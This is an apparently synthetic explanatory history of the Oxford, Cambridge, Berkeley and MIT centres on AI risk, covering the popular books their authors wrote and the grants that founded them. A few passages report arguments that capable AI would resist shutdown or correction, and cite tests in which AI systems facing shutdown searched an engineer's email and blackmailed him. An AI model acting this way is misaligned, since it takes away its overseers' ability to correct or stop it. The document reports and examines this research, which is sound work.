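# University centres on AI risk around the authors of popular AI risk books: Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and MIT

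## The books, their authors and the university centres

Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley founded four research centres to study, among other subjects, whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently harm humanity. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the physicist Max Tegmark redirected his research group to the same problem. Several people who led or worked in these groups also wrote popular books on the dangers of AI. Six of these books came out between 2014 and 2020 and brought the subject to readers well beyond universities.

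In this literature, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users actually want. Technical safety research uses mathematics or experiments to study AI safety, while AI governance is the study and design of rules, institutions and policies for AI. The five groups differ considerably in how much technical and governance work they do.

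| Centre | University and host department | Founded | Author linked to it | First main funder | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, also Toby Ord | James Martin, IT entrepreneur | Closed in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2012 | Martin Rees | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder (seed money) | Open |
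| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2016 | None as head; Murray Shanahan's university is a partner | Leverhulme Trust | Open |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley, Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy | Open |
| Tegmark's research group | MIT, Department of Physics | No launch date | Max Tegmark | No founding grant known | Active |

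The two Cambridge centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, when the university launched it as an umbrella for them and a newer sister centre (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). According to the institute, both were still running in September 2026. Its staff list that spring, *People*, had Sonja Amadae as director of CSER and Stephen Cave as academic director of the Leverhulme centre. At Berkeley, Russell was still director in November 2026, when Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reported a talk he gave in India. Unlike the other centres, Tegmark's group is a professor's laboratory, and its subject changes when his does.

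### Six books and a shared worry

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He described how machines might overtake human intelligence and argued that people may get only one chance to keep control of them. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* in 2015. It is a short introduction to how engineers might build human-level AI, by copying the brain or by some other design, and what could come after. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark imagined life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software, and described a range of futures with and without people.

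Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed AI in *On the Future* (2018) alongside climate change, biotechnology and space travel. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed reducing the risk by building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers both natural and man-made dangers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, and judged unaligned AI the largest risk, with a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. He based these figures on his own judgement rather than a model. Ord also helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing most good. Several of the centres later drew donors and staff from the movement.

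The authors disagree about dates and odds, but they all worry that a capable system with a badly specified goal would resist correction.

The first half of that worry concerns goals, because designers have to state what they want and the statement usually leaves something out. This hardly matters with a weak machine. Russell's example is a robot that can only roll around a laboratory and obey commands such as "go to the lift", so its makers can foresee nearly everything it might do. But a system with wide powers in the outside world may meet the goal as written in ways that nobody intended. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too.

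The second half of the argument is about what happens when people notice the mistake and try to switch the machine off or give it a different goal. Either would stop it from pursuing its original goal, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to prevent both, whatever that goal is and even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom worked out the argument before his book, in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), which the Future of Humanity Institute counts among its key papers.

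All of this depends on the system being both capable and steadily devoted to some goal, and today's systems may not be like that. Russell now gives a somewhat different account. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (November 2026) reports him saying that around 2020 the field stopped trying to build rational pursuers of objectives and "started just imitating human beings". On this account, a system trained on human writing picks up the wish to stay alive along with everything else. His evidence is a set of tests in which systems that expected a shutdown searched the email of the engineer responsible and blackmailed him. Russell goes further than this evidence when he calls the cause an "instinct", because the tests show only how the systems behaved in scenes that researchers had staged.

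In October 2026, OpenAI, one of the frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general AI models), had just scrapped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra. Russell discussed the decision in an interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a report on the interview by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He said people take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he thinks is unattainable, and imagine a one-off procedure after which the system can run by itself.

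### Which came first

A reader who discovers the centres through the books could easily suppose that the books came first. Mostly they did not.

Oxford's institute opened nine years before *Superintelligence*, and the book grew out of work there. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's earliest researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". An early manuscript was circulating at a conference the institute held in January 2011. *The Precipice* also came out of the institute, fifteen years after it opened. At Cambridge, CSER started in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book and six years before the one by its co-founder Rees. Russell opened his centre three years before he published *Human Compatible*.

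The Leverhulme centre is less clear-cut. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced it that December, after Bostrom's and Shanahan's books had been published, and the announcement quoted Stephen Hawking as saying that superhuman AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But its director was Huw Price, a philosopher who wrote none of the six books. The MIT case has no such date. According to his MIT faculty page, *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for his first quarter-century in research, and the physics of intelligence has since become his main subject.

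The dates rule out the claim that each author's book led to his own centre at Oxford, CSER and Berkeley. It is more plausible that *Superintelligence* made it easier to raise money for its author's institute and perhaps for others. Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, adds that Elon Musk praised the book in public and soon became a donor. These observations don't isolate the book's effect, because AI was also coming out of a long slump in the same years and donors could see that for themselves. Sandberg also warns that his account, an insider's, "will not be unbiased".

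Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest donor to this field, said its 2016 grant to the Berkeley centre was meant to establish AI safety as a research field. It expected an academic centre to make the subject easier to enter and to place it inside mainstream machine learning. It chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. Open Philanthropy mentioned his textbook but did not give any popular book as a reason for the grant. Bostrom's book may have helped persuade it earlier that the subject deserved money, but the grant write-up does not settle this. Russell already had a chair and several research grants, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantial further funding.

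The authors also knew one another well before most of the books appeared. Bostrom and Tegmark published a paper together in *Nature* in 2005 on bounding the risk of a planet-wide catastrophe. Russell gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy of AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford in 2013. Price explains in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that the centre opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. It seems that one small circle produced both the books and the centres, and that patrons interested in that circle paid for the centres.

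### How a university research centre works

A research centre has its own name, director, budget and rooms, but its host department, the faculty or department it sits within, usually employs the staff and controls hiring and accounts. A centre can therefore have plenty of money and still be unable to appoint the person it wants. In Oxford, members of the philosophy faculty sat on the institute's appointment panels, and Sandberg reports that it was nearly impossible to hire senior staff whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

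Universities pay for permanent posts out of their own long-term budgets, normally expect the holder to teach, and let them stay until retirement. Bostrom joked to Ough that a philosophy faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, forty years later, hires a replacement to do the same. Nearly everything else in a research centre is funded by soft money, meaning time-limited grants and gifts. Martin's gift initially funded the Oxford institute for three years. From 2005 to 2016, by Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of its income came through the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

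The Oxford institute relied on short-term grants and gave people contracts of two or three years. Sandberg roughly estimates that it offered an extension to about 30 per cent of them. He defends this by saying that the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute could take a chance on an unusual candidate only with a short contract. The drawback of relying on grants was that staff spent part of the early years on less relevant projects, because grant-makers would fund them.

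Cambridge still works this way. Early in 2026 it advertised a post at CSER, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, with funds for three years "in the first instance". Even the directorship has depended on a gift. According to the grant notice *University of Cambridge*, support from the Future of Life Institute, the charity Tegmark chairs, let CSER offer a full five-year position to Matthew Connelly, who was to start in July 2023. By May 2026 the director was Amadae. The Leverhulme centre had funding for longer than most, through a ten-year core grant, but the tenth anniversary of its launch fell in October 2026.

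Berkeley's arrangement is more secure in one respect, because the professors on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's staff list, *Our People*, hold posts in ordinary departments, mostly at Berkeley and some at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. If every grant to the centre ended, Russell would still be a professor of computer science with students. The postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists are more exposed to a loss of funding, as is an executive assistant employed by an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

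The centres also get their students through the universities. A doctoral student applies to a university's degree programme, and a professor in the department that runs it can take the student on. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist affiliated with the Berkeley centre, invites prospective students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name. Supervisors can also come from other departments. Subhash Kantamneni took a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT with Tegmark, a physicist, as his adviser, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025). In 2018 the Oxford institute began to pay scholarships to doctoral students in other parts of the university, including lawyers, engineers and zoologists. Cambridge's umbrella institute runs its own master's and doctoral programmes, so the advertised CSER post includes teaching, examining and admitting master's students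 as well as research.

A host department's measure of success also determines whose work it wants to keep. Niel Bowerman, the Oxford institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Computer science departments judge work differently. Berkeley's faculty biographies mention best-paper awards at conferences, and a paper on making a learning algorithm safer can win one as readily as a paper on making it faster. When AI researchers doubted that there was any science in AI safety, the Oxford group began to publish at AI conferences too. This helped make the subject respectable among computer scientists, but they did not decide on the institute's contracts.

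## Two centres before the books: Oxford from 2005, Cambridge from 2012

### A small share of a large gift

James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and later helped bring computing into business and government. By 2005 he thought that university researchers had become too specialised to deal with the century's largest problems, and that June he gave Oxford the money for an interdisciplinary school. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, put the gift at £60 million, while Ough gives more than £70 million and calls it the biggest donation the university had then received. The endowment would pay the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School) £3 million a year, according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The school would spend some of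 this on research institutes, most of which got three years of funding based on a project outline with defined objectives.

Nick Bostrom was then coming to the end of a two-year postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He had met Martin a few years earlier. He heard of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve healthy people's abilities. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. Ough also repeats a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for major donors, but treats it as institute lore.

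According to Sandberg, the school gave Bostrom's institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 through an initial grant and its extensions. That is about £200,000 a year, or only a fifteenth of the school's original annual income. In the early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

The school had no building for its institutes. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way", and CORDIS described it as a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows, with the institutes arranged around them. The institutes therefore needed homes elsewhere in the university, and the obvious one for Bostrom's was the faculty where he already worked. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006), an essay for the World Economic Forum's annual publication, gives both the faculty and the school as his address. The faculty had more say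 in how the institute ran, and its staff interviewed Anders Sandberg when he applied for a job. This arrangement was convenient for a three-year project, but the faculty's rules on hiring and money later led to a long conflict.

### How the institute worked

Bostrom told Ough that he was looking for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work on subjects that did not yet have a clear method. He wanted them to have as few distractions as possible, so staff had no teaching duties and very few planning meetings. They were hired on short contracts, most of which the institute did not extend. Sandberg thinks these contracts selected for people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. They presumably also put off good candidates who needed more security.

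The mix of disciplines took time to develop. Sandberg knew neuroscience and could build websites, but the other early research fellows listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a volunteer compilation, worked on ethics or on decisions under uncertainty. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, joined in 2011. Sandberg says that some recruits had to produce work that the faculty on the appointment panels could understand.

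In its early years, from November 2005 to July 2007, the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books among its publications. Its staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. The pressure eased as the institute found donors who attached fewer conditions.

### From human enhancement to catastrophic risks

The Future of Humanity Institute announced four research programmes on its first web page: global catastrophic risks, ways to maximise human potential, the ethics and public perception of enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. Artificial intelligence was mentioned there once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology.

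In practice the Oxford group began with human enhancement, partly because there was money for it. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project in which the group studied drugs and other means of improving memory and thinking. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test", which applies when someone objects that raising people's intelligence would do more harm than good. The test is to ask the objector whether lowering it would be an improvement. If the answer is no, the objector must explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Otherwise there is reason to suspect a bias towards whatever already exists. The test can't show that a particular enhancement is safe, and an objector may have a good answer, such as the difficulty or harm involved in moving from one level to another.

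The institute moved closer to machine intelligence with a May 2007 workshop on whole-brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain and reproducing its function in software. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a technical roadmap the next year. If the method worked, engineers could build an intelligent machine by copying an existing brain, without first understanding how intelligence arises.

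The work on catastrophic risks grew over the same period. In July 2008 the institute held a four-day conference on them, and that September Oxford University Press published a collection of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. AI was one subject among several. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of superintelligent machines, and Martin Rees of Cambridge wrote the collection's foreword. In February of that year, the Oxford Martin School's *Understanding the future of humanity* (2008) had introduced an interview with Bostrom by naming three subjects, enhancement, catastrophic risks and uncertainty, but not AI.

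The problem with studying such risks is that nobody can count past cases of human extinction. Ord, Sandberg and their colleague Rafaela Hillerbrand worked on one consequence of this. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the calculation itself may contain an error. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

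Suppose scientists argue that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is wrong. If the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand when the argument is wrong, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The three authors applied this reasoning to the fear that particle accelerators might create something that could destroy the planet, and found weaknesses in earlier safety assessments. However, the chance of disaster when the argument is wrong is itself a guess.

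The institute also looked for readers outside universities. In November 2006 its staff helped start Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality and the future. The discussion forum LessWrong later grew out of the blog, and many of those who followed the new Cambridge centre did so on this forum.

### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

By 2010 the institute was winding down its work on enhancement. Sandberg says this was because AI and catastrophic risks had come to seem more urgent, and because the academic debate on enhancement had settled into positions that further papers were unlikely to change.

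Bostrom had already estimated in a 1997 paper that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. But AI became central to the institute's academic research only with the book on existential risks that he began in 2009, which was to have a single chapter on AI.

The chapter outgrew the book because, in Sandberg's words, the risk from systems able to improve themselves was "much deeper and wider than initially expected". Some of the papers that he and his colleagues wrote alongside it were about timing. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom published a survey of expectations about machine intelligence, and their later surveys asked AI experts directly. Sandberg thinks the main finding of these studies is that the experts disagree, and he also doubts that their forecasts are accurate.

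Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong argued for what they called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If this is true, a machine will not necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not establish which ones engineers are likely to build.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked in 2012 whether people could contain a powerful AI by letting it only answer questions. They concluded that such an "oracle" might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, because its answers would influence the people who read them.

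A study group at the institute discussed Bostrom's drafts as he wrote, and some of the papers came out of its meetings. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the January 2011 conference where an early manuscript circulated. The institute held a second conference on AI in December 2012.

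The Oxford Martin School funded much of this. Its *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that the school's direct funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg records a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a new programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The programme's best-known result, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs, had little to do with existential risk.

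The book came out in 2014, about five years after Bostrom began it. A funder with fixed objectives might well have asked for the general book he first planned, or at least for something sooner. The Martin School did require defined objectives, so his freedom probably came as much from the renewals and the institute's very broad purpose as from the terms of the original gift.

### Cambridge announces a centre

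Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003) examined humanity's chances of surviving the century, two years before Bostrom had an institute. In 2012 Rees proposed a centre at Cambridge together with Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to found the internet telephone company Skype and who occasionally visited Bostrom's institute.

A LessWrong post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), dates the first announcement to April of that year, but its author had not heard of the centre until the press covered it in November. Wider publicity began on 25 November with the University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012), in which the founders noted that the university had recently turned 800 and said they hoped to improve its chances of reaching 1,000.

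Many newspapers and websites picked up the story, and some reduced it to a single danger. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre would study robots taking over the world. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, gave a fuller list that also included nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change. Price's own concern was that AI could endanger people without being hostile. Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reports that he compared this to the way people have endangered other animals by spreading across the planet and using up what the animals live on.

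The centre was still mainly a plan, and its founders had neither premises nor long-term funding. Coghlan described an initiative that "wants to create a centre", and the university told Associated Press that the centre would launch in 2013. A later submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the British government's assessment of university research, nonetheless gives November 2012 as the founding date, and most histories use that date.

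Price turned to Oxford for help soon after the announcement. In January 2013 the two groups submitted a joint application, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research. The lead applicants were Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The grant would have funded a five-year research programme. By late summer the application had passed two rounds of assessment, and the applicants expected a final decision at the end of the year.

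Meanwhile, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, an existing Cambridge centre, agreed to host the new centre and provide logistical support. The founders recruited an advisory board that included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. The magazine Aeon reports that Bostrom also became an adviser.

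Tallinn made the first donation, to cover set-up costs. It paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, time spent writing grant applications, and part of the salary of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Bostrom's institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed to manage the centre for six to twelve months and later became its founding executive director. The centre still had no researchers. The founders hoped to hire a team in spring 2014 if the European bid succeeded, and expected to wait longer if it failed. In February 2014, fifteen months after the announcement, Price, Rees and Tallinn gave what the South China Morning Post called the centre's first public lecture.

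### Two ways to start

In Oxford, Bostrom had a donor, a salary and, within months, a colleague, but few people outside a small circle knew of him. For several years he and his staff wrote papers on enhancement while they worked out which questions mattered most. The Cambridge founders were already well known and could quickly draw an audience or recruit an advisory board. But Price and Rees had secure positions and other work, so the centre needed somebody else to run it. The LessWrong post's author saw this at once and wrote that the results would depend "hugely" on whom they chose.

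Because of the publicity, people also kept asking about progress when the founders had little to report beyond grant applications. Bostrom's institute had faced fewer such questions in its first years, because hardly anyone was waiting for results.

By 2012 the Oxford group had spent seven years building a literature and a network, and the Cambridge founders could draw on both, so the two centres were not founded independently. Part of Tallinn's gift went to Oxford, where it paid for part-time staff to take over some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's duties.

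## The founding grants of 2015 and 2016

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom's institute and the new Cambridge centre both depended on short grants and gifts, and Russell had no centre. By the end of August 2016, Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, had together committed about $30 million to research on the future of AI. Musk's money funded a worldwide competition in which Bostrom and Russell both won grants. Both also had a part in the Leverhulme award.

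### The Puerto Rico conference

Much of this began with the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and several colleagues had founded in 2014. Tegmark was its president and taught at MIT, but the institute did not belong to the university, and volunteers did all its work. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend of talks. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Tallinn, CSER and the institute supplied the money and organisational help.

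The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from passing on one another's remarks without permission. After the 2012 headlines about robots, scientists with reputations to protect had reason to welcome these rules. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Russell, Shanahan and Tegmark.

Superintelligent machines took up only part of the programme, which also had long sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, and on how and when people might build human-level AI. On the Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", a rapid process in which AI systems improve themselves far beyond human ability. All six authors except Rees are in the group photograph, although *Superintelligence* was the only one of their six books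 published by then.

People mainly interested in unemployment or self-driving cars could therefore attend without accepting Bostrom's argument. The open letter that followed called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and the Future of Humanity Institute soon counted more than 5,000 signatories, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Signing it required only agreeing that AI should do what people want, so the number is weak evidence of how many signatories feared superintelligence.

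Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute drafted the letter along with a longer document on research topics, which they later published as an article. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) listed examples of such topics and stressed that the list was not exhaustive. The examples ranged from economics and law to computer security and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. They also included systems that might outperform people at most mental tasks. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute published the original document alongside a call for grant proposals.

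### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. CSER (2015), which already had Musk as an adviser, said most of the $10 million would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and policy. The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round. It offered grants for projects by individuals or small teams, and larger grants for new centres on policy and forecasting.

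GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the awkward conditions in detail, because Open Philanthropy, which then shared staff with the charity evaluator, worked closely with the institute on the round. Musk's money had to go out in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years, while most applicants wanted the same sum in each year of their project. If the institute had spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects, it would have had $500,000 left over in each of the next two years, with no project ready to use it. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to cover such gaps and to fund good proposals that would otherwise have missed out. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

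In return, Open Philanthropy gained some influence over the choice of projects. Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who then advised it and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for eleven proposals in the first review, of which ten went forward and four won grants.

There were nearly 300 applicants, and on 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 awards. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, puts the total at about $7 million, but its current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The announcement listed recommended amounts, which may explain the difference. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

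Bostrom received $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the round, for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence that Oxford and Cambridge were to run jointly. It was the only centre grant awarded. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make his institute the largest in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

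Russell's award at Berkeley was much smaller, at $342,727 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. It was for work on systems that learn what people want by watching them. Owain Evans at Oxford won a grant to work on a problem with the same approach. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the goal that best explains someone's behaviour, and the usual methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them. A program built on that assumption would conclude that a student who put off an essay to watch television cared more about television. Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination and other lapses, and planned to compare their conclusions with what people said about their own preferences.

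The competition's organisers and applicants knew one another. Dewey, who did much of the administration, worked for Bostrom. GiveWell disclosed in its write-up that five applicants had links with Bostrom's institute, as did one of the analysts who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. The staff who attended the panel's final meeting thought it had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring established academics or the existing AI safety community. They were not detached observers, but they published their complaints about the process, including that the institute running the competition had not always drawn their attention to problems with proposals.

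They also thought that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application less worthwhile. GiveWell suggested that this might be one reason few funded projects dealt with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. This was a serious gap in hindsight, because nearly all of today's most capable AI systems rely on deep learning.

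Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy was less sure what difference the money had made. Many projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost, and it had grown more worried that researchers might describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. The clearest effect outside the competition came from the letter, which partly prompted an official at the National Science Foundation, the main American government funder of basic science, to contact Russell. He persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its own calls for proposals.

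### The Leverhulme award

The Leverhulme Trust had announced its own competition on 10 December 2014, before the Puerto Rico meeting. It offered up to £10 million over ten years for each new research centre and set no theme. In the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, the Trust asked for "disruptive" thinking, a mix of disciplines and a topic that mattered to society, and said that it often backed riskier research. Each British university could lead one bid.

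Each university could put forward only one proposal, so it had to hold its own contest first. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blogging administrator describes advertising the scheme to academics, asking for short outlines and dreading the emails that would follow. Cambridge chose a proposal that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, had helped to develop. The proposal's subject was wider than CSER's. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the new centre would build on the Puerto Rico agenda and keep long-term safety at its core, but would also study topics such as autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence.

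The proposal drew on people who had worked together before. Price would direct the centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy, and Bostrom, Shanahan and Russell would lead the work at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. Price and Bostrom had already applied together to the European Research Council in 2013. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Price also credited the humanities centre that had taken in CSER, saying that nobody could have put together such an ambitious bid without its experience.

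Cambridge won its funding from the Leverhulme Trust in December 2015. According to the Leverhulme Trust (2016), the other three winners were centres for forensic science at Dundee, new materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The Trust said the Cambridge centre would "develop a new interdisciplinary research field" on the long-term impacts of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities, mostly from April 2017. He thought ten years of funding would help make the subject one where talented people could expect a lasting career.

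### Five years of money for Berkeley

Russell's share of the Leverhulme grant was about $1.5 million over the ten years, roughly a tenth of the total. He also had his award from the Future of Life Institute and about $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency. He had already committed most of this money or soon would.

Open Philanthropy had talked to Russell several times about funding his work, and in 2016 it made AI risk a major priority. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years on 29 August. Besides the reasons described earlier, Open Philanthropy had studied how earlier donors built new academic fields, and its impression was that the successful ones very often paid for a university centre. It knew of no other donor likely to provide substantial money soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7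 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy preferred not to wait because it thought long-term support would help him recruit.

The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its own technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. If Russell spent the grant evenly, he would need other donors to reach that budget, so the forecast was partly a guess about whether they would give. Open Philanthropy later made further grants to Berkeley, as well as large ones to Bostrom's institute.

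### What the donors asked for

| | Musk, through the Future of Life Institute | Leverhulme Trust | Open Philanthropy at Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the donor wanted | Research that made AI "robust and beneficial" | An original, interdisciplinary centre on any subject | A centre for AI safety under Russell |
| Length of support | Up to three years, paid as one-year grants | Ten years | Five years |
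| What the university or its staff decided | How to carry out the winning project | Which proposal to enter, and therefore the subject | Which of several suggested topics to study, and whom to recruit |

The Future of Life Institute's grants were the shortest and the hardest to use. The institute paid year by year, so some grantees found it difficult to plan appointments and get their universities to approve them. It also capped overheads, the charge a university adds for buildings and administration, at 15 per cent of the grant. Universities often charge much more, and some applicants did not know when to raise the matter with their own institution.

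The Leverhulme scheme required more of the university than Open Philanthropy's grant did. Cambridge could enter only one bid, on any subject, and chose AI, so its leaders had committed themselves to the centre before any money arrived. Open Philanthropy chose both the subject and the professor. This was quicker and put its new centre in a computer science department, but it also tied the centre closely to that professor.

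### How far the books caused the gifts

Musk gave the open letter as his reason. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had already praised *Superintelligence* in public, was an adviser to CSER, and had just shared a session with Bostrom. The quotation also comes from a press release by the charity that received his money, which naturally wanted to stress how widely researchers agreed. Bostrom had every reason to credit his own book, but he did not do so in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, where he said that there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk had decided to do something about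 it. The book probably did much to interest Musk in the problem, and the conference then gave him something to fund.

Bostrom's influence on Open Philanthropy is easier to find. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which sets out the case for funding this work, uses his example of a factory machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as it can. It adds that Russell had similar concerns. But the donor's staff had also attended the Puerto Rico conference, two months before they named AI a priority. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the conference had impressed it and had seemed to make many prominent newcomers take the issue more seriously. A commentary on the Berkeley grant, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, says that the Future of Life Institute helped to win over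 Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at GiveWell, and so led to the grant. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) says that the conference helped to launch everything the institute achieved that year.

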